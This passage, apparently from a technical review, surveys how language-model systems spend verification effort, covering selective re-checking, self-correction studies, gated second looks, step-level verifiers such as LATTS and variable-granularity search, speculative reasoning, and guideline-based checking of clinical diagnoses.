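The selective system gained 8 to 10 points over a single attempt and beat self-consistency by at least 2 points, apparently with about a third of the tokens. But the token counts are hard to explain. About half the questions showed disagreement, so for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, comparing steps on those questions alone should have taken about 729 tokens per question on average, yet the reported total is 592, including the samples used to detect disagreement. The accuracy gain of about 2 points from comparing steps on fewer questions is also surprising, because it would mean that the comparisons spoiled more answers than they corrected on questions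 where the samples had agreed.

The system's main weakness is that it never checks wrong answers the generator repeats. Wan and colleagues argue that more computation would be wasted on questions the model consistently gets wrong, because they are beyond its ability. That may be true of drawing more samples from the same model, but a different kind of check, such as substituting the answer back into the problem, could still expose the error.

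*VERIHARNESS* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model's repeated attempts agree on a wrong value. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each of 434 banking, consulting and legal tasks ten times, and the study examined 1,692 claims in the results. When all ten attempts agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one had the right value in 74% of cases, but the most common value was right in only 47%.

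VeriHarness uses the same model as generator and verifier, but the verifier can also search the source files and run code. The verifier carries out two separate investigations. In the first, it finds a claim on which the attempts differ and looks for the check that best separates the candidate values. It aims for the largest expected information gain, but judges this informally rather than calculating it.

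In one worked example, three attempts report a company's revenue for 2025. Two give 100 million, from a draft report, and one gives 120 million, from the final report. Rereading the draft would confirm that it contains the 100 million figure, but wouldn't show which figure is correct. Checking the version history does, because it shows that the final report replaced the draft. If the verifier had given 100 million a probability of two thirds and 120 million a probability of one third, this check would remove all 0.92 bits of its uncertainty.

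The second investigation looks for errors that all the attempts share. In the revenue example, every attempt gives the figure in dollars, but the source file shows that it should be in euros. The model then reads both sets of findings in a fresh context, picks the best attempt and corrects it where the evidence supports a change. If the evidence doesn't settle a claim, the system records it as unresolved.

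The table gives average scores on five benchmarks of office, spreadsheet and coding work. Every method except the single attempt had the same ten attempts to work with.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Best-of-10 with a judge | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Verifier with the same files and tools, choosing an attempt | 49.4 | 51.6 |
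| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| Verifier with the same files and tools, also revising | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| VeriHarness, also revising | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best attempt for each task, chosen using the official scores | 62.7 | 63.1 |

About half of the gain from choosing an attempt came from access to files and tools. The rest came from the procedure and from a library of written instructions about what to check in each kind of document. For Claude Opus 4.8, removing the library lowered the final score from 56.1 to 53.8. The system scored 54.3 when it investigated only disagreements and 52.6 when it investigated only shared claims, so each investigation found errors that the other missed.

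Errors that the attempts shared remained hard to catch. On the banking, consulting and legal tasks, choosing an attempt gained 6.1 points where the attempts had disagreed, but only 0.6 where all ten had given the same answer. The second investigation never rejected a shared claim that was right, but it accepted many that were wrong. In about 70% of those cases, the verifier confirmed a correct intermediate result but missed an error in a later step. When Zhang and colleagues let the model write new instructions based on its past failures, it added a warning not to treat a recalculation as confirmation just because it matched the attempts.

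Choosing among ten attempts with VeriHarness cost $1.44 per task using Gemini 3.5 Flash and $3.92 using Claude Opus 4.8, and the version with revision cost about three times as much. These figures exclude generating the attempts, which accounted for most of the total cost. The researchers spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or at least $38 for every ten. VeriHarness is useful if a system already has ten attempts, but its gain over a single attempt is expensive. It checks claims in finished documents, so its results don't show how well the approach would work on the steps of a mathematical solution.

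### Models correcting themselves without outside evidence

VeriHarness looks for evidence before it changes an answer. A simpler approach, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction, is to ask the model to reconsider its answer without new information.

Models often fail to correct their own errors even when they have the necessary knowledge. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models responded to the same errors in their own output and in text from someone else. On average, they failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in someone else's text. The rate was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model than most of those tested. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding the word "Wait" reduced these failures by 89.3%.

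Starting a new conversation and presenting the solution as someone else's may help, but it is unlikely to solve the problem completely. The models in *Verification Mirage* judged answers in a fresh context, with the source hidden, and still favoured their own errors.

Whether reconsidering helps overall depends on how many answers were right to begin with. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models on GSM8K, on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and on Corr2Cause (questions about whether a causal claim follows from given correlations). Asking for a revision every time lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Two of the results show why the effect varies:

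| | Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K | Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 381 (35.0% of wrong answers) | 122 (35.0% of wrong answers) |
| Right answers spoiled | 44 (19.1% of right answers) | 159 (5.4% of right answers) |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Both models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, but the smaller one changed a much larger share of its right answers to wrong ones. It still gained far more accuracy because it had few right answers to lose. The larger model started above its break-even point of about 87%, the initial accuracy above which repair ruins more answers than it fixes. The smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, normally solves most GSM8K problems, so the test's first prompt probably lowered its initial accuracy, and a better one might have achieved much of the same gain.

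Reconsidering barely changed two other models' scores on GSM8K. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after, because it never changed an answer from right to wrong or the reverse. Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong answers but changed 31 right ones to wrong, so its total fell from 1,220 right answers to 1,216.

The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for reconsidering the same BoolQ answers, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral instruction lowered it least. Instructions that pushed harder for a change increased changes from right to wrong more than changes from wrong to right.

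Self-correction works better when the model can easily test its answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on SAT, a logic puzzle in which each variable must be set to true or false so that every condition holds. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only means going through the conditions. Reconsidering their answers raised accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 78.6% to 92.7% for DeepSeek V3.1. No model changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong.

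On general reasoning and expert knowledge questions, the models changed up to 13.25% of their answers from right to wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that rate on multiple-choice reasoning questions, where it corrected 12.75% of its answers. Gemini 3 Pro improved only from 84.0% to 85.1% on the same questions, perhaps because it had already checked its work or had less room to improve. Stav and colleagues also had two models rate how easy different kinds of reasoning question were to check, and the gains tended to be larger where checking was easier. SAT was the only benchmark built purely around easy checking, so its very low rate of harmful changes may not extend to other tasks.

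### Deciding which answers to reopen

A gate chooses which answers the model reconsiders, which can prevent some harmful changes but also some helpful ones. In Zhang's tests of Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, initial accuracy was 80.8%. Always reconsidering lowered it to 72.3%, while using a gate raised it to 86.0%. But for a larger Qwen coding model on Corr2Cause, always reconsidering raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while the gate left it at 56.1%. These gate results are exploratory because Zhang could not confirm that every gate's settings came from data separate from the test data.

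Dip and colleagues tested a gate more carefully in SEVRA, their system for deciding when a finished answer needs a second look. They had Qwen3-4B attempt 2,000 MATH training problems, then tried three kinds of second look on every attempt. The table gives corrected and spoiled answers as shares of all 2,000 problems.

| Second look | Final accuracy | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
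| None | 78.85% | – | – |
| Continue the solution, checking every operation | 89.75% | 13.25% | 2.35% |
| Find the earliest error and recompute from there | 89.80% | 12.40% | 1.45% |
| Construct and run at least two checks of the answer | 91.35% | 13.70% | 1.20% |

They chose the last kind. In the prompt, they suggest reconstructing the equations, testing units or bounds, substituting the answer back, or solving the problem by an independent route. The model must keep its answer if every check passes and repair it otherwise. In one case, the model first gave a wrong answer for the smallest positive perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers, then corrected it to 27 (8 + 9 + 10) on the second look.

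Dip and colleagues used the recorded results to train gates that predict whether a second look will correct an answer. This differs from predicting whether the answer is wrong, because a second look is wasted if the model repeats its mistake. The main gate was a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, which read the problem and the attempt. They set its threshold using a fifth of the training problems and left it unchanged for the tests.

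| Test | Policy | Accuracy | Answers reopened | Answers spoiled | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Short first attempt | 59.0% | 0% | – | 4,313 |
| MATH500 | Always take a second look | 75.5% | 100% | 2.2% | 8,125 |
| MATH500 | SEVRA | 76.3% | 48.2% | 1.0% | 7,104 |
| MATH500 | Longer first attempt | 76.0% | 0% | – | 5,124 |
| GSM8K | Short first attempt | 93.40% | 0% | – | 1,180 |
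| GSM8K | Always take a second look | 93.40% | 100% | 1.25% | 2,932 |
| GSM8K | SEVRA | 94.47% | 3.0% | 0% | 1,335 |
| GSM8K | Longer first attempt | 94.54% | 0% | – | 1,157 |
| CommonsenseQA | Short first attempt | 76.49% | 0% | – | 2,234 |
| CommonsenseQA | Always take a second look | 72.32% | 100% | 5.94% | 4,794 |
| CommonsenseQA | Self-consistency, five samples | 78.38% | – | 1.56% | 11,343 |

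On MATH500, SEVRA's 0.8-point lead over always taking a second look was not statistically significant (p = 0.103), but it significantly reduced harmful changes, from 2.2% to 1.0% (p < 0.001). It still made almost as many corrections, 18.3% of answers compared with 18.7%, as inferred from the net figures.

On GSM8K, SEVRA reopened only 3% of the answers and made no correct answer wrong, and its 1.1-point lead was significant. On CommonsenseQA, where reopening every answer lowered the score by 4.2 points, self-consistency gained 1.9 points but used about five times as many tokens as a single attempt.

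SEVRA reopens whole answers, not individual steps. The second pass may find a wrong step while checking the answer, but the gate doesn't indicate where an error might be.

### Unfinished attempts and a longer first try

The short first attempt had a limit of 4,096 tokens, and 45.4% of the MATH500 attempts reached it before finishing. Those attempts were responsible for nearly all of SEVRA's gain:

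| MATH500 attempts | First attempt | Always take a second look | SEVRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 98.2% | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| Cut off at the limit | 11.9% | 48.7% | 49.1% |

Attempts that the limit had cut off accounted for 16.9 points of SEVRA's 17.3-point improvement. A rule that reopened only those attempts would have scored about 75.7% without a trained gate. The same pattern appeared on GSM8K, where only 38 of the 1,319 attempts hit the limit and a second look raised their accuracy from 15.8% to 52.6%. On the finished attempts, SEVRA left accuracy at 95.7%, while a second look at all of them lowered it to 94.6%.

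Among the cut-off MATH500 attempts, constructing checks brought accuracy to 48.7%, compared with 43.0% for continuing the solution under the same limit, so the second look did more than give the model time to finish. But if the main problem is a lack of space, the obvious alternative is allowing more space from the start.

Dip and colleagues tested this by doubling the first attempt's token limit to 8,192. Accuracy on MATH500 rose to 76.0%, almost the same as SEVRA's, with 28% fewer tokens and no review of the first attempt. On GSM8K, the longer limit used slightly fewer tokens than the short one, because fewer attempts ended without a clear answer and needed another call to extract it. A higher limit doesn't necessarily increase token use, since the model can stop when it finishes.

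They advise adjusting the length of the first attempt before adding a gate. The results for finished attempts suggest that a gate would add much less once few attempts were cut off, at least for this model on these mathematics problems. A selective second look may still be worthwhile if the operator needs a record of explicit checks or wants to limit harmful changes. They leave to future work how best to combine a longer first attempt with a second look.

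Dip and colleagues examined individual attempts and found that in some, the second look repeated the same wrong derivation. In others, it replaced a right answer after misreading the problem or inventing an error. A gate can reduce these wrong replacements by leaving more answers alone. Repeated derivation errors are the hardest to correct and require a different model or outside evidence.

### Revising more than once

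After revising an answer, a system must decide whether to try again and which version to keep. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (Liang and Kawaguchi, 2026) describes a controller that makes this choice after each draft. The controller can return the latest draft, return a fallback answer, or get criticism from a judge and revise again, up to four times.

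For each option, the controller estimates the probability of ending with a right answer, then subtracts one penalty for any extra computation and another if its estimates were unreliable in similar cases. Liang and Kawaguchi set the computation penalty at 2 percentage points of accuracy for four rounds. A revision that would use a quarter of that computation is therefore worth making only if it raises the expected accuracy by more than half a percentage point, before any penalty for unreliable estimates.

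They tested the controller on reasoning problems with answers that a program could score:

| Policy | Accuracy | Computation, relative to four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| First draft only | 60.3% | 24% |
| Best fixed number of rounds | 68.1% | 63% |
| Four rounds every time | 68.8% | 100% |
| Controller | 68.4% | 53% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from revising, and a fixed number of rounds achieved almost the same gain. The controller mainly saved computation, using about 16% less than the best fixed policy. Over four repeated runs with one model, it also used less computation than a more standard method of learning when to continue, but neither method had a clear advantage when accuracy and computation were considered together.

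If a system keeps its earlier answer, it can go back to it when a revision is worse. But as Zhang points out, a system that generates a revision before deciding whether to accept it has already used the computation. To save that computation, it has to predict from the current answer that revising isn't worthwhile.

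## Spending checks while the solution is being written

When a solution is checked only after it is finished, the generator may have already built later steps on an error. Checking during generation can catch the error before that happens, but it usually takes more checks.

### What an early check saves

Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the generator gets each one right 95% of the time, independently. The whole solution is then right only 36% of the time. With a perfect check, a system could write complete solutions until one passed, which would take 2.8 attempts on average, or about 56 steps and 3 checks. It could instead check each step right after writing it and redo any that failed, which would take about 21 steps and 21 checks. Checking early saves 35 steps of writing and adds 18 checks, so it is worthwhile if a check takes less computation than writing 1.9 steps.

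The saving would be smaller if generators reliably noticed their own early errors. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, tested this on competition mathematics problems. They gave reasoning models the working for a solution, without the sentences stating the answer outright, and let them continue. They left the working correct in one version and changed the resulting number by 1 or 10 in the other. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs reached the right answer 94.8% of the time from the correct version and 28.5% from the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%.

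That test is severe because the models started from a complete, convincing solution that reached a wrong result. Liao and colleagues also built a benchmark of problems with flawed first steps, on which eight models lost at most 11.4% in accuracy. The effect of an early error evidently depends on the kind of error.

One method saves computation with a single early check. The system writes the first 512 tokens of 64 solutions, scores them with a process reward model, finishes the 16 that score highest and takes a vote among them. If each full solution takes 10,000 tokens, this uses about 185,000 tokens instead of 640,000, or 71% fewer. In tests with four models on four benchmarks, the method cut computation by up to 70% while matching the accuracy of a vote among all 64 solutions.

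### Choosing which candidate steps to check

Qu's system makes decisions about checking throughout the solution. It treats verifier calls as the main cost and tries to avoid wasting them on poor candidates. Each candidate step has a fixed format that names an operation and what it applies to, such as expanding the bracket in a particular equation. At each point in the solution, the system does the following:

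1. It collects candidate steps from the generator, along with any stored steps that fit the current situation.
2. It discards candidates that break fixed rules. A candidate might contain an undefined symbol, use an operation that doesn't apply to the current equation, or contradict a recorded fact.
3. It ranks the remaining candidates by their estimated distance from the goal plus a learned correction. Lower scores are better.
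4. It uses the spread of these scores to set the number of verifier calls, k.
5. It sends the top k candidates to the verifier and continues from the best one that the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts none, the system tries again or goes back.

The rules take very little computation but catch only explicit violations. In the fraction problem, they would discard a line that introduced an undefined y. They would probably let 5x = 6x − 7 through, because it is well formed and uses only known symbols.

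Qu trained the learned correction to rank candidates the verifier accepted above those it rejected. The training data came from practice runs in which the verifier judged every candidate that passed the rules. The reported number of verifier calls covers only the test problems, so a designer would need to add the calls made in those practice runs.

The number of calls is

k = k₀ × [1 + β(σ/σ̄ − 1)], kept between a minimum and a maximum,

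where σ is the standard deviation of the ranking scores at this point, σ̄ is a typical value of σ, k₀ is the usual number of calls, and β controls how strongly the number responds to the spread. With k₀ = 4 and β = 1, a point with half the typical spread gets 2 calls, and a point with one and a half times the typical spread gets 6.

It isn't clear that a wide spread should lead to more checks. Suppose four candidates score 0.90, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. The spread is wide, but there is an obvious favourite. If they score 0.48, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the spread is narrow and the ranking gives little reason to prefer any of them. The formula gives more calls to the first group. Qu argues that checking many candidates is wasteful when scores are concentrated, but also that extra checks are more valuable when candidates are close. The formula follows only the first argument. Before adopting the rule,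 a designer should test whether extra checks help more when the spread is wide or when it is narrow.

The table gives results on MATH500 for a one-billion-parameter generator.

| Method | Verifier calls per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 0 | 30.6% |
| Majority vote among 64 solutions | 0 | 44.6% |
| Best-of-64 | 64 | 42.4% |
| Beam search | 64 | 51.8% |
| Check every candidate step | 64.0 | 45.0% |
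| Apply the rules, then check every remaining candidate | 58.0 | 47.6% |
| Add ranking by distance, with a fixed number of calls | 54.0 | 51.8% |
| Full system | 44.8 | 55.2% |

The full system beat beam search by 3.4 points with 30% fewer verifier calls. The paper's abstract puts the reduction at 44%, which doesn't match these figures.

The last two rows don't isolate the effect of varying the number of calls, because the full system also adds the learned correction. A cleaner test would keep the full ranking and use a fixed number of calls that also averaged about 45 per problem.

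No allocation rule can help when the generator proposes no correct step. Qu found that this limit was clearest on the hardest fifth of the problems. A stronger generator helps here. With a three-billion-parameter generator, the system reached 67.0% at the largest budget tested.

Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, use the spread among candidate steps to decide how many continuations to write, instead of how many candidates to check. They measure spread by how much the steps differ in meaning, using the model's internal representation of each step's last token. When the candidates are similar, the system keeps only the two with the highest scores and writes two continuations of each instead of four. When they differ, it runs the full search.

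With Qwen3-32B on MATH500, this reduced the tokens used by a beam search with a process reward model by 23%, while accuracy went from 86.3% to 86.0%. The largest saving was in Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly returns to promising partial solutions and extends them. Token use fell by 90%, from about 134,000 to 14,000 per problem, and accuracy went from 88% to 89%. But that search was unusually wasteful to begin with, because the generator's confidence guided it. When a process reward model guided it instead, the search used about 28,000 tokens per problem without the method and 35% fewer with it.

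Candidates that look similar can lead to different answers. The lines 5x = 6x − 7 and 5x = 6x − 14 differ by one number, but the first leads to 7 and the second to 14. Huang and colleagues' mathematical argument for their method doesn't address this problem, because it concerns how much uncertainty remains in the model's answer after a candidate is written. After either line there may be none, so the argument would support a small budget where the choice of candidate matters most.

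### Rewriting a step until it passes

Uscidda, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *LATTS*, use a process reward model to decide how many times to rewrite each step. Their system, whose name stands for Locally Adaptive Test-Time Scaling, works as follows:

1. The generator writes a candidate for the next step.
2. The verifier gives it a score between 0 and 1.
3. In the threshold version, the system accepts the candidate if its score is high enough. In the probabilistic version, it accepts the candidate with a probability equal to its score, so a step that scores 0.55 has a 55% chance.
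4. If the system rejects the candidate, the generator writes another, up to a limit of 32.
5. If all 32 fail, the system gives up, takes the highest-scoring candidate, deletes the previous step and redoes it, or restarts the solution. The designer chooses one of these fallbacks in advance, and the system can use it up to eight times.

LATTS is only partly selective, because it scores every step at least once. It adapts the number of rewrites, and therefore the number of further checks, to the difficulty.

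Let a be the probability that the system accepts a new candidate. Uscidda and colleagues define the difficulty of a step as Δ = 1 − a. There is always a first try, and with probability 1 − a it fails and the system is back where it started. Without the limit of 32, the expected number of tries E therefore satisfies

E = 1 + (1 − a)E, which gives E = 1/a = 1/(1 − Δ).

Suppose the generator expands the bracket in the fraction problem correctly half the time, and the verifier scores the right line 0.95 and the wrong one 0.15. With a threshold of 0.5, the difficulty is 0.5, so the system needs two tries on average and accepts only the right line. In the probabilistic version, the average chance of acceptance is 0.55, so the system needs 1.8 tries on average, but 14% of the lines it accepts are wrong. An easy step whose candidates all score 0.98 takes 1.02 tries on average. At a difficulty of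 0.97, the system would need 33 tries on average, and there is a 38% chance that all 32 permitted tries fail.

This measure of difficulty depends on the verifier as well as the generator. If the verifier gives low scores to a correct but unfamiliar step, the system will spend most of its effort rewriting that step. If the verifier gives the wrong line a score of 0.97, the system will probably accept that line at once.

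In one example, a model had to add 2, 5/3 and 1. The system accepted the first five steps of the solution without a rewrite. At the sixth, the generator wrote that the sum was 12/3, which scored 0.11. Its first rewrite repeated the mistake and scored 0.06. The second gave the correct sum, 14/3, which scored 0.95, and the system continued from there.

Uscidda and colleagues tested LATTS on MATH500 with a one-billion-parameter generator and a seven-billion-parameter verifier. With about 100,000 generated tokens per problem, the probabilistic version was about 15% more accurate than beam search. To reach 50% accuracy, it needed about a tenth as many tokens. They also report 50-fold and up to 100-fold savings in other comparisons, so the saving depends heavily on the accuracy level chosen for the comparison. When the small model generated 32 solutions per problem and took a weighted vote, it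 matched a single attempt by the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

These comparisons count generated tokens, including those in rejected steps, but leave out the verifier's computation. The verifier has seven times as many parameters as the generator, so it does about seven times as much computation per token. If it reads every candidate once and reuses its earlier computation for the rest of the solution, the total is about eight times the amount estimated from generated tokens alone.

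The omission doesn't explain the advantage over beam search, which uses the same verifier. At a similar number of generated tokens, LATTS with a threshold of 0.99 made about 20 verifier calls per problem, compared with about 80 for beam search. But the omission makes the comparison with majority voting much too favourable to LATTS, because voting needs no verifier. It also leaves open whether the verifier's parameters would be better used in the generator. In the tests by Purohit and colleagues, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model solved 83.0% of MATH500 without help.

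On MATH500, the best threshold depended on how many solutions the system wrote. A threshold of 0.99 was the most accurate for a single solution, but looser thresholds did better when the system voted among many solutions, because they produced more varied ones. On the harder AIME problems, 0.99 was best for any number of solutions, perhaps because even a small error there can ruin the solution.

Among the fallbacks, redoing the previous step was more accurate than restarting and used fewer tokens. This makes sense if the verifier missed an error in the previous step, since every continuation might then score badly. Giving up or taking the best rejected candidate used even fewer tokens but was less accurate.

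Writing and checking candidates one at a time can be slow, so the system can instead write several at once and take the highest-scoring one if any passes. Keeping the average below two rounds per step took batches of two with a threshold of 0.5 and batches of eight with a threshold of 0.99. Larger batches reduce waiting time but use more tokens, because the system may write candidates it doesn't need, up to seven in a batch of eight.

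LATTS also worked without a specialised process reward model. Uscidda and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether each step was correct and used the probability of "yes" as the score. With this verifier, LATTS was slightly less accurate than with the trained one but still more accurate than the other methods. This could be useful in subjects that lack a process reward model, although the verifier in this test was up to 70 times the size of the generator.

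### How often to call the verifier

A system can also use fewer checks by letting the generator write several steps between them, but an error can then spoil more work before the system finds it. In the earlier example of a 20-step solution, the system could run a perfect check after every g steps and have the generator rewrite the whole block if it fails. If each step is right with probability p, the expected number of steps written is 20/pᵍ and the expected number of checks is 20/(g·pᵍ).

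| Steps between checks | Steps written, p = 0.95 | Checks, p = 0.95 | Steps written, p = 0.70 | Checks, p = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 21 | 29 | 29 |
| 2 | 22 | 11 | 41 | 20 |
| 4 | 25 | 6 | 83 | 21 |

Checking every fourth step saves 15 checks and adds fewer than four steps of writing for the strong generator, but it saves only 8 checks and nearly triples the writing for the weak one.

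Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, found a similar pattern with real generators and imperfect verifiers. They were partly responding to signs that checking every step is redundant. In one of their tests, more than half of the changes in a verifier's score over two steps were smaller than 1% of the score range. Their variable-granularity search repeats this cycle:

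1. Score B₁ × B₂ partial solutions and keep the best B₁.
2. Extend each of these by g − 1 steps without checking.
3. Write B₂ alternatives for the next step of each one, then return to the first stage.

With g = 1, this is ordinary beam search. When g is the length of the whole solution, it becomes best-of-N. The computation for a solution of L steps is about

2·B₁·(L/g)·[T·(g − 1 + B₂)·G + α·B₂·V],

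where T is the number of tokens per step, G and V are the numbers of parameters in the generator and verifier, and α is in effect the number of tokens the verifier processes per call.

Suppose the system keeps 16 partial solutions and writes four alternatives for each. With g = 1, it writes and scores 64 steps for every step of progress. With g = 3, it writes an average of 32 and scores about 21. Checking less often therefore reduces writing as well as scoring, because the system writes alternatives only right before a check.

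Chen and colleagues set α to 1 in their calculations, as if the verifier processed one token per call, but in practice it has to read at least the new step. This assumption makes little difference with a seven-billion-parameter generator, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier and 50 tokens per step, where the estimated saving from raising g to 3 is 50% with α = 1 and 53% with α = 50. If the two models swapped sizes, however, the assumption would leave out about four fifths of the total computation. Their estimates are therefore more reliable for small verifiers than for large ones.

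They tested three pairs of models on MATH500:

- Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the strongest generator, did best with a check every three steps. Its highest accuracy was about 4 points above the highest with a check at every step. It also reached 88% with about a quarter of the computation that checking every step needed to reach 87.5%.
- Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, paired with a larger verifier, did best with a check every two steps. Checking every four steps lowered its accuracy.
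- Llama-3.2-3B, which has no special training in mathematics, did best with a check at every step.

Harder MATH problems generally needed more frequent checks. But on AIME, where the problems are harder still, less frequent checks tended to work better for all three pairs when plenty of computation was available. Chen and colleagues suggest that wider exploration helps more on AIME, or that the verifier's scores are less useful there. If the scores are inaccurate, each additional check is another chance to discard a good partial solution. The best interval between checks therefore depends on how reliable both the generator and the verifier are on the given problems.

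They then used 250 separate problems to choose an interval for each difficulty level and number of generations. One version chose the most accurate interval, and the other chose the longest interval that was at least as accurate as checking every step. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with relative computation in brackets.

| Method | 64 generations | 128 generations | 256 generations |
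|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 87.6% (11,952) | 87.4% (23,904) | 87.2% (47,808) |
| Beam search | 87.0% (12,010) | 89.3% (24,021) | 88.8% (48,042) |
| Diverse tree search | 89.2% (12,010) | 89.7% (24,021) | 89.5% (48,042) |
| Interval chosen for accuracy | 90.1% (6,145) | 90.1% (12,290) | 90.4% (28,189) |
| Interval chosen to save computation | 88.6% (5,543) | 89.9% (11,086) | 90.4% (28,189) |

The paper's summary reports gains of up to 3.1 points over beam search and more than 52% less computation, but these figures come from different settings. The 3.1-point gain came with 64 generations and 49% less computation. With 128 generations, the version designed to save computation used 54% less than beam search and gained 0.6 points. The summary also reports a gain of 3.6 points over best-of-N, but that result used intervals chosen on the test problems.

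Diverse tree search, which explores several separate branches to keep the solutions varied, is a harder baseline to beat. With 64 generations, the most accurate version of variable-granularity search beat it by only 0.9 percentage points, or four or five problems out of 500. The saving of about half the computation is much clearer than the gain in accuracy.

This method chooses the interval between checks based on the problem's difficulty, then checks on that schedule however safe or doubtful the current step looks. It takes the difficulty from MATH's labels, but a system facing a new problem would have to estimate it.

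Checks can also come more often than once per step. In *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025), the generator writes only the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of each candidate step. A process reward model scores these fragments, and the generator finishes only the best ones. On three mathematics benchmarks, this used 1.4 to 9 times less computation than scoring complete steps, at similar accuracy.

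If each token adds an independent amount with the same variance to the verifier's score for a step, the correlation between the score after τ tokens and the score after all L tokens is √(τ/L). The verifier would then need to read 64% of the step to reach a correlation of 0.8. In practice, the correlation exceeded 0.78 after 32 tokens and 0.9 after 64.

But these correlations measure how well an early score predicts the verifier's later score, not whether the step is right. In 5x = 6x − 7, the error is in the last number. No verifier could find it from an earlier fragment, because the correct line also begins with 5x = 6x.

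### Using step checks to save time

Step checks can also make a large model faster. In speculative reasoning, a small model drafts steps, and a larger model takes over when a draft isn't good enough.

ConfSpec, by Liu and He, drafts five steps at a time. The large model writes its own version of each in parallel, and the system compares the pairs in order until it finds a mismatch, keeping the drafts before it. If the first pair doesn't match, the large model writes the next step. The large model still writes a version of every step, so the speedup comes from working in parallel rather than from reducing how much that model writes.

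The small model judges the pairs and passes its less confident judgements to the large one. The table gives averages over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding, using DeepSeek models with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters.

| Who judges the drafts | Accuracy | Speed relative to the large model alone |
|---|---|---|
| No drafts, large model alone | 82.0% | 1.00× |
| Large model judges every pair | 81.8% | 1.42× |
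| Threshold 0.95 | 81.7% | 1.56× |
| Threshold 0.90 | 81.5% | 1.68× |
| Threshold 0.80 | 72.6% | 1.83× |
| Small model judges every pair | 60.9% | 2.17× |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 made the system about 9% faster but reduced accuracy by nearly 9 points. On AIME problems, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 49.4%. Letting through only a few more bad steps can reduce accuracy a lot, because each one can affect many later steps in a long solution.

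On its own, ConfSpec averaged 1.68 times the large model's speed with the DeepSeek models and 1.30 times with Qwen3 models. Its maximum speedup, 2.24 times on MATH500, required a second method that drafts individual tokens.

In the system by Purohit and colleagues, the large model writes only the steps whose drafts score badly. This can reduce the large model's work, but their main system samples 16 drafts of every step and, after a rejection, 16 replacements from the large model. Sampling also produced most of the accuracy gain. With one draft per step, accuracy on MATH500 was only 0.6 points above the large model's, compared with 2.4 points for the full system and 1.9 points for a majority vote among the large model's own solutions. The full system took about 11% less time than a method that judged drafts with a process reward model, but that comparison doesn't show whether it was faster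 than running the large model once.

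## Checks that need expert knowledge

A short program can show that 2(3x − 7) is not 6x − 7, but no program can settle whether a patient's symptoms justify a diagnosis of pancreatitis or whether the next step should have been a scan. Specialists could judge such steps, but their time is expensive. One alternative is to give a model the written guidance that specialists follow and look up more of it when the case is doubtful.

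*Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026) presents GLEAN, a system that uses clinical guidelines to verify diagnoses by a language-model agent. The agent works through a patient's hospital record, requests examinations and names a disease. Each step consists of what the agent observed and what it did in response. The patients had diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the colon), cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas).

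### Adding up evidence in log-odds

If p is the probability that the final diagnosis is right, its log-odds are ln[p/(1 − p)]. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.20. By Bayes' rule, each step adds its own evidence to the total:

log-odds after a step = log-odds before it + ln [P(step | diagnosis right) / P(step | diagnosis wrong)],

where both probabilities take the earlier steps into account. Suppose the agent diagnoses diverticulitis and the probability starts at 0.5.

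| Step | How many times likelier if the diagnosis is right | Evidence added | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient reports pain in the lower left abdomen | 3 | +1.10 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| An examination finds no fever or tenderness | 1/3 | −1.10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A scan shows inflamed pouches in the colon | 9 | +2.20 | 2.20 | 0.90 |

Multiplying step scores can only lower the total, but here a later step can restore confidence that an earlier one removed.

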